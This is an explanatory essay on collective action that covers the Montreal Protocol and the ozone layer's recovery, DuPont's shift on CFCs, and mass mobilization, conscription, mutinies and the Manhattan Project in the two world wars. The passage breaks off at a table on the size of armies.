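Antarctica loses far more ozone than other places because of its winter weather. A ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps extremely cold air, where clouds form. Reactions on the cloud particles turn stable chlorine compounds into forms that attack ozone when sunlight returns in spring. This is why the hole opens each year around August and closes by the end of the year.

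### From a prediction to a treaty

In the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock built an instrument that could measure traces of CFCs. He found that nearly all the CFCs released so far, about a billion pounds, were still in the air, but he assumed they were harmless. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would eventually happen to the CFCs and published the chlorine theory in *Nature* in June 1974. It attracted little publicity until they presented it at a large chemistry conference that September.

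For the next ten years the theory remained a prediction. Scientists estimated future ozone losses with computer models of the stratosphere, and the estimates changed as knowledge of the chemistry improved. After a National Academy of Sciences report predicted a loss of 16 percent, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed broad limits on CFCs in 1980. But in 1982 and 1983 the Academy put the likely loss at only 2 to 4 percent. Projections also depended on how fast CFC use would grow. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, notes that assuming growth of 2.5 percent a year instead of 1.2 percent raised the projected harm to public health by 90 percent. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but it adopted no further limits in the early 1980s.

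In March 1985, some twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen far more steeply than any model had predicted. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, researchers still disagreed about whether chlorine or natural changes in the atmosphere had caused the loss.

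The evidence became much stronger almost at once. American researchers flew through the hole and found chlorine monoxide, as the chlorine theory predicted. In March 1988, an international review called the Ozone Trends Panel found that ozone had also fallen over the northern hemisphere, by 1.7 to 3 percent over the year and by up to 6 percent in winter. Governments then tightened the treaty in several steps.

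| Year and place | Main change for rich countries |
|---|---|
| 1987, Montreal | Halve the production and use of CFCs by the end of the century |
| 1990, London | End CFCs by 2000, and pay into a fund for poorer countries |
| 1992, Copenhagen | Bring the end date for CFCs forward to 1996, and limit the milder substitutes called HCFCs |
| 2016, Kigali | Cut back HFCs, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

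### How the treaty works

The protocol limits both what a country produces and what it consumes. It defines consumption as

production + imports − exports − amounts destroyed.

A country that makes 100,000 tonnes, imports 5,000, exports 30,000 and destroys none counts as consuming 75,000 tonnes. Governments can enforce these limits at chemical plants and ports, without inspecting individual refrigerators. The limits weight each gas by how much ozone it destroys, so a country can choose the cheapest cuts within each group of gases.

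Trade rules discouraged countries from staying out. Members could not import CFCs from non-members or, after the London revision, export CFCs to them. A country that stayed out to sell CFCs would lose most of its foreign customers, while one that relied on imports would lose its suppliers. These rules were a selective incentive in Olson's sense, applied to states. The treaty also came into force only after at least eleven countries, representing two thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it. A country could therefore join without fearing that its main competitors would all stay out.

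Poorer countries needed a different incentive. Rich countries had consumed more than 80 percent of all CFCs, and developing countries argued that they should not have to pay for a problem they had not caused. But their use was growing quickly enough to undo the cuts elsewhere. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the rich countries agreed to a Multilateral Fund that pays the added cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India joined only after that agreement. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

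Panels of experts review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. The scientific panel draws on hundreds of researchers, and the chairs of its latest report come from Britain, the United States and Rwanda, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). After a review, governments can tighten the limits on gases the treaty already covers without ratifying a new treaty. The rules allow a two-thirds majority to bind the rest, although in practice governments have decided by consensus. A single reluctant parliament therefore has less power to delay a stricter limit than to delay a new treaty.

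### The state of the ozone layer

The amount of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000. It has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* by the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency. In a 2022 assessment, scientists projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if countries kept to their policies.

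The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to this trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, that hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite measurements began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, and notes that ozone concentrations inside the hole stayed above those of the worst years in the early 2000s.

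A better test is whether ozone is returning where and when the chemistry predicts. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) compared satellite observations with the pattern that models predict as CFCs decline, by month and altitude. It found a match that natural variation alone was unlikely to produce. However, Suzanne Paulson of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Kovac, in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*, that the hole was healing more slowly than scientists had predicted. According to research covered in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), full recovery could be delayed by up to ten years by space debris and leaks of feedstocks, which are ozone-depleting chemicals used to make other products. The protocol largely exempts feedstocks because its original negotiators expected factories to use up nearly all of them.

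Scientists may also find it harder to follow the recovery. WMO warned in September 2026 that the global network of ground stations that track the ozone layer is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Two months later, governments discussed new stations, especially in the global South, to measure the gases that the treaty controls, but could not agree on terms for the host countries.

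These gas measurements matter because the treaty relies on countries to report their own production. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one of the main CFCs had been rising for several years, although countries had reported almost no production. Stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon after the discovery. Measurements now also show more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere than reported emissions can explain.

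### Haas's case for the experts

Haas argues that an epistemic community drove the agreement. Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to the same journal issue defines such a community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. The definition excludes a lobby whose members want the same law for unrelated reasons, and scientists who agree on the chemistry but have no view on what governments should do.

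The theory starts from uncertainty. Most ministers in 1985 could not have judged for themselves what CFCs did in the stratosphere, so they did not know what their country's interests were. They turned to experts, who gained influence over what governments wanted. Experts who hold posts in ministries and international organizations can make that influence last. If they convince one powerful government, it may put pressure on the others.

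In the ozone case, the community consisted of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers in several countries. They gathered information, passed it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped write the resulting policies. They gained influence partly by persuading individuals and partly through what *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* calls the "capture" of channels through which governments made decisions. The paper's most important claim is that the experts changed the situation for every other government and company by influencing the United States and DuPont.

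The evidence comes from more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where the UN Environment Programme has its headquarters, and from files of that programme and the US State Department. These sources are good evidence of who talked to whom but weaker evidence of how much the talking mattered, because people who worked on a successful treaty may overestimate their own part in it. The journal issue's method for dealing with this is to compare countries where experts were active with countries where they were not, and to compare the same country over time.

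Britain had excellent atmospheric scientists, three of whom had discovered the ozone hole, yet its government resisted strict limits in 1987. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, prepared its position in a committee of the past, present and future chairs of its environment ministers' meetings. Once Britain was no longer on the committee, the committee could support stricter controls, but Britain could still block them in the full Community, which decided by consensus. By early 1989, after two reports from a British scientific review group, Margaret Thatcher's government was hosting a conference on protecting the ozone layer, and the Community had agreed to end CFCs altogether.

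Britain changed its policy after new evidence emerged, which fits the theory. But by then ICI, Britain's largest CFC producer, had also accepted that CFCs would disappear, so we cannot separate the influence of scientists from that of industry in this case.

### DuPont's reasons

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and more than half of America's. In 1974 it promised to stop making them if credible research showed a serious threat to health or the environment, but then spent years arguing that the research was too uncertain. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why the company changed its position.

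By the mid-1980s, the most common CFCs earned little profit. The industry had more factories than it needed, and DuPont had to give large customers substantial discounts. Its chemists had identified possible replacements in the late 1970s, but the company expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. No customer would pay that while CFCs remained available, so DuPont stopped funding the research in the early 1980s. A worldwide limit on CFCs would create a market for the replacements. They were difficult to make, which would keep most competitors out, and CFCs were such a small part of the cost of a refrigerator that buyers would hardly notice the higher price.

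In June 1986, two DuPont employees, the chemical physicist Joe Steed and the atmospheric scientist Mack McFarland, began reviewing the evidence. They found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every assumption they tried. Senior managers accepted their advice to support a worldwide freeze, and the company announced its new position that September. In March 1988, Steed and McFarland, who was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel, recommended that DuPont almost entirely stop making CFCs, and management agreed in less than a week.

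A DuPont witness told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. That may be true, but the company had worked out the commercial consequences in 1986. Its vice-president for external affairs argued that competitors would announce their own withdrawal if DuPont waited, and he wanted DuPont to get the credit.

The commercial explanation does not easily explain the timing. DuPont had known since the late 1970s that replacements existed and would cost more, yet it did not ask for worldwide limits until 1986. In the meantime, scientists had discovered the hole, production had started to grow again, and EPA officials had said that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and Kevin Fay, the head of an industry lobbying group, believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted first. The science and the threat of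 regulation made limits likely, and profit made them easier for DuPont to accept.

DuPont's interests also don't explain how strict the treaty was. The company wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, and in 1987 it still said publicly that the science justified a limit on production but no immediate cut. It accepted the 50 percent cut because it feared stricter rules at home. It did not get everything it wanted later, either. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted the HCFCs that DuPont had hoped to sell, and electronics companies switched to washing circuit boards with water or stopped washing them.

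Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary. McFarland's career supports this view, since he worked with outside scientists while employed at DuPont and brought the science to its managers. But agreement on the science did not settle policy. In 1986, DuPont and the EPA had similar evidence, but DuPont recommended a freeze and the EPA recommended an 85 percent cut. Haas's theory explains well why both had come to think that CFC production could not keep growing, and commercial interests explain much of why their recommendations differed.

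### What acting alone was worth to the United States

The EPA estimated that carrying out the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion. The economist Scott Barrett and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein both cite the agency's estimate that the United States would gain more than $1 trillion even if no other country cut its CFCs. These figures meet Olson's condition for acting alone, F × V > C, since the American share of the benefit was at least 47 times the cost. Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century, and its dollar value depends heavily on how one prices a life and discounts the future. The agency also prepared the figures to support its own rules. Still, acting alone would have been worthwhile unless the agency had overestimated the benefits nearly fiftyfold.

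The world's countries were therefore what Olson called a "privileged" group. But cuts by the United States alone would have protected the ozone layer only partly. American manufacturers had already lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the spray ban of the 1970s, while European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays. The treaty gave Americans the benefit of other countries' cuts as well, and its trade rules kept production from moving abroad.

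The calculation treats the United States as one person. The benefits went to hundreds of millions of people, many not yet born, while the costs of the change fell first on a few industries. Olson would expect the industries to organize and the beneficiaries not to, and this is roughly what happened in the early 1980s, when chemical companies and their customers formed a lobbying group to resist the EPA's proposals. The $1 trillion alone could not have produced a policy. DuPont's change of position mattered so much because it removed the best-organized opponent.

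### What shoppers had already done

In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, this put as much as 25 percent of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC sprays and New York required labels on them. Federal agencies proposed a ban only after demand had begun to fall.

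The shoppers faced Olson's problem in an extreme form, since one person's can of hairspray made no noticeable difference to the ozone layer. They probably acted anyway because switching was so easy. Pump sprays and roll-on deodorants were widely available, so even a weak sense of duty was enough. Companies also did some of the organizing. When Johnson Wax changed its propellant, its customers stopped buying CFCs without making any decision. This makes it hard to separate what shoppers did from what companies and legislators did because they expected shoppers to object.

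The loss of the spray market left the American industry with too many factories, which kept prices and profits low for the next ten years. DuPont therefore had less to lose in 1986. The market had also collapsed too quickly for the company to bring out a less harmful propellant, which gave it a reason to prefer a planned transition the next time. The ozone hole then revived public concern. Senator John Chafee introduced bills in 1987 to restrict CFCs. He asked the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, whether the bills had helped in the treaty talks, and Benedick said yes. DuPont's own fear of strict American rules makes that answer believable, although a witness might well say the same to any senator in Chafee's position.

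Shoppers could not have solved the problem alone. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the earlier fall in CFC use. People could switch deodorants, but they could not buy a refrigerator with a safer coolant until chemical companies produced one. Public interest also faded once the sprays had gone, and for several years the industry faced little pressure to do more.

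The treaty itself was a case of elite coordination. It required the cooperation of the governments of the main producing and consuming countries and fewer than six large chemical companies, and those best able to block it came from the same small group. Ordinary people had to do very little, since the replacement chemicals came in the products they already bought. But without the earlier turn away from aerosol sprays, DuPont would probably have had a more profitable business to defend in 1986 and less reason to fear what the American public might demand next.

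## Mass participation in the two world wars

The governments that fought the world wars needed years of service and work from millions of people, unlike those that protected the ozone layer. The United States had 2.9 million men under arms in 1918 and 12.1 million people in its forces in 1945, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *A Century of Serving*. Most people did what their governments asked, but in 1917 and 1918 large numbers of French, Russian and German servicemen refused, with very different results.

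### What Britain and the United States needed

More than 16 million Americans served during the Second World War, two thirds of them draftees, according to Macmillan's *Building a Citizen Army*. The Selective Service System's *Induction Statistics* lists 10,110,104 men drafted between November 1940 and October 1946. The draft itself depended on unpaid volunteers, who staffed the more than 6,000 local boards that registered over 30 million men in their own communities. Britain, with about a third of America's population, had around five million people in its forces by 1945.

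American carmakers stopped building civilian cars in February 1942 and switched to military production, but the new assembly lines still needed workers. American aircraft factories employed fewer than 100,000 people in 1939 and about two million at their peak in 1943. Many of the new workers were women. The number of American women in the workforce rose from about 14 million in 1940 to 19 million in 1945, and the number of British women in paid work or uniform rose from about five million in 1939 to more than seven million in 1943.

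Before the Second World War, income tax fell mainly on the better-off. About 4 million Americans paid it in 1939, and more than 40 million did in 1945. In Britain the number roughly tripled, to over 12 million. Both countries also began requiring employers to deduct the tax from wages, the United States in 1943 and Britain in 1944, so ordinary workers had little chance to refuse to pay it unless they stopped working.

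About 85 million Americans, roughly three in five, bought war bonds during the Second World War, but banks, insurers and other firms lent the government most of the money it borrowed. From 1941, Britain received a large part of its supplies from the United States under the Lend-Lease programme. Small savers' bond purchases helped hold down prices, because people were earning good wages while the shops had little to sell, and money put into bonds could not be spent on scarce goods.

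British rationing began with bacon, butter and sugar and, like American sugar rationing, involved nearly everyone. Both countries had illegal markets, especially in meat and petrol. Britain did not ration bread or potatoes until after the war, so nobody had to break the law to fill their stomach.

### How governments obtained cooperation

Olson thought people in a large group would need a private reason to comply, and conscription gave each person one. This worked less well when people refused together. Britain banned strikes in July 1940 and sent disputes to compulsory arbitration. In January 1942, a court fined about a thousand striking miners at Betteshanger colliery in Kent and jailed three of their union officials, but the strike went on. The mine's owners settled on terms close to what the men wanted, the government released the officials, and hardly any of the miners paid their fines.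 The state could have imprisoned the miners for this, but then they couldn't have mined coal.

Ministers generally preferred to bargain with unions. Ernest Bevin, who had led Britain's largest union, became minister of labour in May 1940. Under his Essential Work Order of 1941, workers in vital industries could not leave their jobs without permission. In return, their employers could not freely dismiss them and had to guarantee a minimum weekly wage. American union leaders promised not to strike after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and a federal board helped unions keep their members for the length of a contract. American union membership grew from about 10 million in 1941 to more than 14 million in 1945. Despite the promise, about half a million coal miners went on strike in 1943.

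Governments also tried to share the burden visibly. Everyone received the same basic ration, and the rich paid very high taxes. Men could no longer pay to avoid the draft. In the American Civil War, a drafted man in the North could pay the government $300 instead of serving. Congress had meant the fee to make exemption affordable for ordinary workers, but it was almost a year's wages for an unskilled labourer, and people complained that the poor were fighting a rich man's war. Congress banned such payments in 1917.

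The effect of propaganda is hard to isolate, because people who saw the posters were also subject to the draft and the ration laws. It is easier to isolate for war bonds, since nobody had to buy them. In September 1943 the singer Kate Smith asked radio listeners at intervals over 18 hours to buy bonds, and raised about $39 million in pledges. The sociologist Robert Merton interviewed a hundred listeners. Many thought Smith was making a sacrifice by staying on the air so long, and felt they should do something in return. The interviews cannot establish how many would have bought bonds anyway, but they suggest that people responded to signs that others were doing their share.

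### Contingent consent

*Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1998), by the political scientist Margaret Levi, builds a theory of military service around this kind of reciprocity. Levi argues that most citizens of democracies are more likely to consent if they believe that the government and other citizens are treating them fairly, which she calls contingent consent. People who give it weigh the costs to themselves, unlike those who would serve in any war, but they also care about doing the right thing, unlike Olson's purely self-interested members. In this theory, penalties both deter shirkers and assure willing people that others will not get away with shirking.

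The theory also holds that people who would otherwise comply may refuse if they think badly of the goal, distrust the government's promises or fairness, or see other citizens refusing (Levi and DeTray, 1992, *A Weapon Against War*). They must also be able to bear the consequences of refusing. They differ from pacifists who will go to prison whatever the war, and from opportunists who simply want to stay at home.

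Levi and DeTray tested these ideas on conscientious objectors, people who refuse to fight on grounds of conscience. The American figures rise steeply.

| War | Objectors per 100 men drafted |
|---|---|
| First World War | 0.14 |
| Second World War | 0.4 |
| Korea (1952) | 1.6 |
| Vietnam (1968) | 5.6 |
| Vietnam (1970) | 14.2 |

Part of the explanation is that objecting became less dangerous. In the First World War, the army drafted 20,873 men whom local boards had recognized as objectors and sent them to its training camps, where many suffered abuse. About 80 percent soon gave up their claim. Courts martial tried 450 men who refused all service and sentenced 17 to death and 142 to life in prison. The army did not carry out the death sentences, but 17 of the prisoners died in jail. In the Second World War, civilian courts tried those who refused, and the maximum sentence was five years. Although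 the second war was much more popular, 6,086 men went to prison rather than serve.

Levi and DeTray take this as evidence that more people dissent when they have less to lose by it. Objectors were more likely to persist or win recognition in the Second World War than in the First, but by Levi and DeTray's own counts, the share of registered men who asked for exemption fell slightly, from 0.27 to 0.21 percent.

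The comparison with Korea is more useful for testing whether people's opinion of a war mattered, because objecting was about as hard as it had been in the Second World War, but the share of men who applied went up. The Vietnam figures reflect several causes. The Supreme Court allowed objections that did not rest on belief in a supreme being, local boards became more lenient, and by 1970 the army was drafting fewer men, which pushed up the ratio. The paper acknowledges that its data cannot separate disapproval of the war from the effect of objecting becoming easier. Objectors were a tiny minority in both world wars, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence of why everyone else served.

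Canada allows a comparison between two communities under the same government. In 1917 it imposed conscription against the opposition of most French speakers, many of whom then evaded the draft or deserted. English speakers were furious because they thought French speakers were not doing their share. Poverty and discrimination do not explain the refusal well. Levi (1997) points out in *Giving and Refusing Consent* that Black Americans volunteered in large numbers for Vietnam, and Irishmen for the British army in the nineteenth century, though both groups were poor and suffered discrimination.

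In the Second World War, the Canadian government promised not to send conscripts overseas. According to the Canadian War Museum's *Conscription*, it conscripted men for home defence in 1940 and asked voters in April 1942 to release it from the promise. The vote counts in Kireev's *Canada. Conscription Referendum 1942* show that 64.5 percent of voters nationwide agreed, while 72.1 percent of those in Quebec voted no. Quebec had a sizeable English-speaking minority, so opposition among French speakers was probably higher. The government had won the vote, but it also had to consider how French Canadians would react if it used the result. It waited until 1944 to send conscripts overseas, and then sent only a limited number.

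The Canadian case is consistent with contingent consent, but it does not establish that unfairness was the main reason people refused. French Canadians also had weaker ties to Britain, where many English-speaking volunteers in the First World War had been born. Australia shows that people may reject conscription without rejecting the war. Its voters rejected conscription for overseas service in 1916 and 1917, while Australian volunteers continued to fight in Europe.

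Fresco (2026) tested Levi's theory using data from Italy between 1862 and 1912. People were less reluctant to be conscripted where more of them belonged to mutual aid societies and where town councils spent more on charity. Levi's theory predicts this, since people in these places had more reason to expect help from their neighbours and local government. But these places may also have been richer or better governed, and either could have made conscription easier to accept.

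### Taxes on the rich

If people serve partly because they think the burden is fairly shared, they may demand that those who stay at home pay. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that this demand led to high taxes on the rich, because once a state had conscripted labour, people could reasonably call on it to conscript wealth as well. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918, and reached 94 percent in 1944.

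Many political scientists had credited democracy instead, because poorer voters might be expected to vote for taxing the rich. Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, compared the two explanations using inheritance taxes in 19 countries over two centuries. Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes in one group of countries with changes in another. Suppose the top rate rises from 10 to 50 percent in countries that raise a mass army, and from 10 to 20 percent in countries that do not. The estimated effect of mobilization is then

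(50 − 10) − (20 − 10) = 30 percentage points.

The calculation assumes that without the war, rates would have risen equally in both groups. The study found very strong evidence that mass mobilization raised inheritance taxes, and little evidence that extending the vote did.

Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar result for income tax in rich countries, according to Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). She found that wars in which more than 2 percent of the population served caused substantial increases in the top rate.

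These findings do not settle why the taxes rose. A country that raises a mass army also needs a lot of money, and it may tax the rich because they have it. Scheve and Stasavage reply that politics mattered more than the need for revenue. According to The New Rambler's *Taxation as Compensation*, they support this by examining the arguments people made for taxing the rich, including that taxes should weigh more on those who can better afford them. They say war added a new argument, that the rich should compensate for the sacrifices of others. But politicians who needed money would also have used whatever argument was most likely to win support.

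Using data from up to 18 countries, Dorr and Shin (2020) find in *War, inequality, and taxation* that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. They argue that conscripts demand higher taxes on the rich as a matter of fairness, while the rich, who expect to lose wealth in the war, press for lower ones. People who serve may therefore have a strong claim to compensation and still not receive it.

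The timing is also awkward for the compensation argument. Britain raised taxes on the rich in its 1909 budget and again early in the First World War, before it introduced conscription in 1916. The American top rate stayed at around 90 percent until 1963, long after most wartime soldiers had gone home. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's later book, describes their explanation that the argument for compensation lost its force as memories of the wars faded. That is plausible, but slowly fading memories could explain tax cuts at almost any later date.

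### Votes for women and the Beveridge report

In February 1918 Britain gave the vote to about 8.4 million women, and supporters of the reform pointed to women's war work. But the new law covered only women over thirty who met a property test, so many munitions workers were too young and had to wait until 1928. The link between wartime service and the vote is clearer for men. Under the old rules, voters had to have lived at the same address for a year, so soldiers were losing their votes by going to war. The government took up electoral reform partly to solve this problem, and the law gave the vote to nearly all men over 21.

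In other countries, women's war work and the vote were not consistently linked. Women could vote in New Zealand, Australia, Finland and Norway before the war. Denmark gave women the vote in 1915 and the Netherlands in 1919, although both had stayed neutral. French women, who had kept the country's farms and factories going, did not get the vote until 1944. In September 1918 President Woodrow Wilson asked the Senate to pass a women's suffrage amendment, calling it vital to winning the war. The amendment fell two votes short and passed the Senate only in 1919, when the country no longer needed women's war work. The war may have brought the reform forward where campaigners had already gained wide support, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for women to win the vote.

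Similarly, the British social policy scholar Richard Titmuss argued that a government that needs its whole population to cooperate in a war has to show concern for everyone's welfare. The best-known example is the report that William Beveridge, a British economist, published in December 1942, at the height of the mobilization. It proposed a single system of social insurance to cover sickness, unemployment and old age, and became a best-seller.

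However, Britain had already introduced old-age pensions in 1908 and some health and unemployment insurance in 1911, so Beveridge was extending existing provision. Neutral Sweden also built a large welfare state. And the British government did not offer the reforms in exchange for service. Winston Churchill's coalition put off most of the legislation until after the war, although more than a hundred members of Parliament voted against the delay in February 1943. The Labour government elected in July 1945 carried out most of the plan. Wartime service may have influenced how people voted, but by then they could get what they wanted by voting, without withholding their labour.

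### Servicemen who refused

In April 1917 the French commander Robert Nivelle promised that a new offensive would break through the German lines. It gained little ground and caused heavy casualties. Over the following weeks, soldiers in 68 divisions refused to return to the front. *Les mutineries du Chemin des Dames (1917)* (2016), from the battlefield museum Caverne du Dragon, estimates their number at between 59,000 and 88,000. Most of the protests took place behind the lines, and few officers were harmed. The men demanded better food, more leave and an early peace, and wanted members of parliament to hear what they had suffered. The historian Denis Rolland has suggested calling the episode a strike of the trenches.

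Philippe Pétain, who replaced Nivelle in May, punished the men but also made concessions. By one count, military courts passed 554 death sentences for individual and collective offences, but the army executed only 23 or 27 men for the mutinies. The high command held back partly because it had too few reliable troops to use against the others. Pétain announced an end to high-casualty offensives, guaranteed leave, and improved food and sleeping quarters. For the rest of the year, the army made only limited attacks with light losses.

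Historians disagree about what the soldiers were refusing. Guy Pedroncini, who first studied the army's records in 1967, thought they had lost confidence in their commanders and objected to a way of fighting that did not work. André Loez thinks many objected to the war itself. He found that only 22 of the 85 affected units had taken part in the April attack, while 19 were fully at rest (reported in Kaufmann 2011), so anger at having fought in a failed offensive cannot explain most of the mutinies. This finding does not rule out Pedroncini's view, because units at rest could still have feared being sent into the next offensive.

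If the men wanted immediate peace, they failed to get it. Loez attributes this partly to the difficulty of acting together across a large army, and partly to the lack of a political party willing to take up their cause. The men could stop an offensive by refusing to advance, but they needed someone to negotiate an end to the war for them.

Russian soldiers went much further. Most were peasants, and 1914-1918-Online's *Between acceptance and refusal* describes their service as a family duty, on the unspoken condition that the state would provide for their families while they were away. Rising prices and shortages broke that understanding. By 1 March 1917 the authorities had detained 195,130 men trying to leave the war zone.

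In February 1917, strikes and food protests spread through Petrograd, the Russian capital. The city's garrison had between 215,000 and 300,000 soldiers, according to *Revolution and Politics in Russia*. When some of them sided with the crowds, the government lost control of the city, and the tsar abdicated within days. *Revolutions (Russian Empire)* (Read, 2014) sets out a rival explanation, in which telegrams from six of the tsar's seven front commanders forced him to abdicate. He had survived more than a year of nationwide unrest starting in 1905, so a few days of protest in one city might not have been enough to remove him. If the telegrams did force the abdication, the February Revolution was partly an act of elite coordination.

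The two explanations can be combined. According to *Army and the revolution 1917*, the commanders abandoned the tsar because they feared that disorder would spread to the front. Soldiers at the front therefore influenced the decision without having mutinied.

The new government wanted to continue the war, but it had to deal with committees that soldiers elected under an order of 1 March. Siegelbaum estimates in *Revolution in the Army* that between 100,000 and 150,000 of about seven and a half million men deserted in the first few weeks. Most of those who stayed would defend Russia but not attack. In *Anton Denikin on Mutiny in the Russian Army, 28 July 1917*, General Denikin complained that committees were voting on whether to obey orders, and that the workers' and soldiers' council in Minsk had refused to authorize an attack by 123 votes to 79. Denikin loathed the committees, but he would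 have found it harder to invent a precise vote than a general loss of discipline. The government attacked in June despite the soldiers' reluctance. The offensive failed, and the army fell apart faster. In October the Bolsheviks took power with a promise of immediate peace.

The German sailors' refusal began with far fewer people. On 3 October 1918, a new German government asked the United States to arrange an end to the war. The navy's commanders secretly planned one last attack on the British fleet, partly to save their officers' honour. Sailors noticed the preparations and feared dying in a battle that could no longer change the war's outcome. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Kiel Mutiny* (2016), the mutiny mainly affected a handful of ships, where men disobeyed orders, left their posts or damaged equipment. The commanders called off the attack on the night of 29 October.

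They then arrested about 1,000 sailors, which caused a much larger revolt. On 3 November troops in Kiel fired on a crowd marching to free the prisoners and killed at least nine people. Thousands more sailors joined the protests, workers went on strike, and soldiers sent to restore order changed sides. German History in Documents and Images' *Sailors' Uprising in Wilhelmshaven (November 6, 1918)* estimates that about 40,000 people took part. Revolution spread across Germany, the emperor abdicated on 9 November, and the armistice followed two days later. The sailors prevented a naval battle and helped bring down the monarchy, but they did not cause Germany's defeat, since its government was already seeking terms.

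In Petrograd and Kiel, the government lost control when the men it relied on to put down a revolt joined the rebels. The French army was in less danger because a third of its divisions did not mutiny and Pétain could offer concessions that left the men still willing to defend their lines.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, needed many workers but did not ask for their informed agreement. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a secret postwar personnel report to find that the project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Because so many left and were replaced, he estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945, roughly one in 250 Americans. Only a couple of thousand worked at Los Alamos and the related sites where scientists designed the bomb. Most of the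 others built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State that produced the uranium and plutonium.

Most workers at the Manhattan Project's plants did not know what the plants were for. Bill Wilcox, who went to work at Oak Ridge in 1943, recalled in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Life at Oak Ridge* that recruiters would not tell him where he would work or what he would do. The public learned about the bomb on 6 August 1945, when President Harry Truman announced that the United States had dropped one on Hiroshima.

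The workers could still leave, and many did. At Hanford, an average of 20 percent of construction workers left or lost their jobs each month, with three resignations for every dismissal. Of those who resigned, 13 percent blamed working conditions, 7 percent living conditions and only 2 percent wages. Illness, family troubles and other jobs accounted for most of the rest. Managers had to keep recruiting, and they held rallies urging people to stay. But the workers' power extended only to what they could see, such as the barracks, and they could not object to a weapon they had never heard of.

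This is a problem for any argument that a government must win people's agreement to whatever it needs their labour for. In Levi's theory, citizens judge a policy's purpose as well as its fairness, but secrecy prevented most of these workers from judging the purpose. They knew they were doing war work, and many would probably have supported the bomb if they had known about it. They were willing to help win the war, but the government used that willingness to carry out a decision in which they had no part.

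Some of the few who knew more objected. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany would not build a bomb. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard urging Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender. The petition did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima. By then the scientists had finished most of the work the government needed from them, so they could no longer stop the project by quitting.

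The government could keep the project's purpose secret partly because the project was small compared with the war. At its peak it employed only about 0.2 percent of the American labour force. The government also divided the work into tasks that made sense on their own, so a person could watch a dial or pour concrete without knowing what the plant produced. The French infantry in 1917 could not have been kept ignorant in this way, because soldiers ordered to attack know what they are being asked to do.

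## How technology changed the need for mass armies

The French infantry of 1917 had some power over their generals because the army needed millions of men in the trenches. States had not always needed so many soldiers, and most rich countries later stopped needing them. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) attribute both changes mainly to technology. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, they argue that railways made armies of millions possible in the nineteenth century and that precision weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth.

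### Railways and precision weapons

Before railways, soldiers walked to a battlefield, but their supplies had to come by wagon or from the surrounding farms. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place after eating everything nearby. Trains could bring food, shells and men in far larger quantities, and the telegraph let commanders direct their movement. France was the first country to make significant use of railways in a war, during its Italian campaign of 1859.

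The study covers thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, each for the period when it ranked as one. In the working-paper version, Onorato and colleagues define mobilization as

size of the armed forces ÷ total population.

A country of 40 million people with 800,000 soldiers therefore has a rate of 2 percent. The count leaves out reserves and colonial troops, and the averages below cover only years of war.

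| Century | Average size of forces | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
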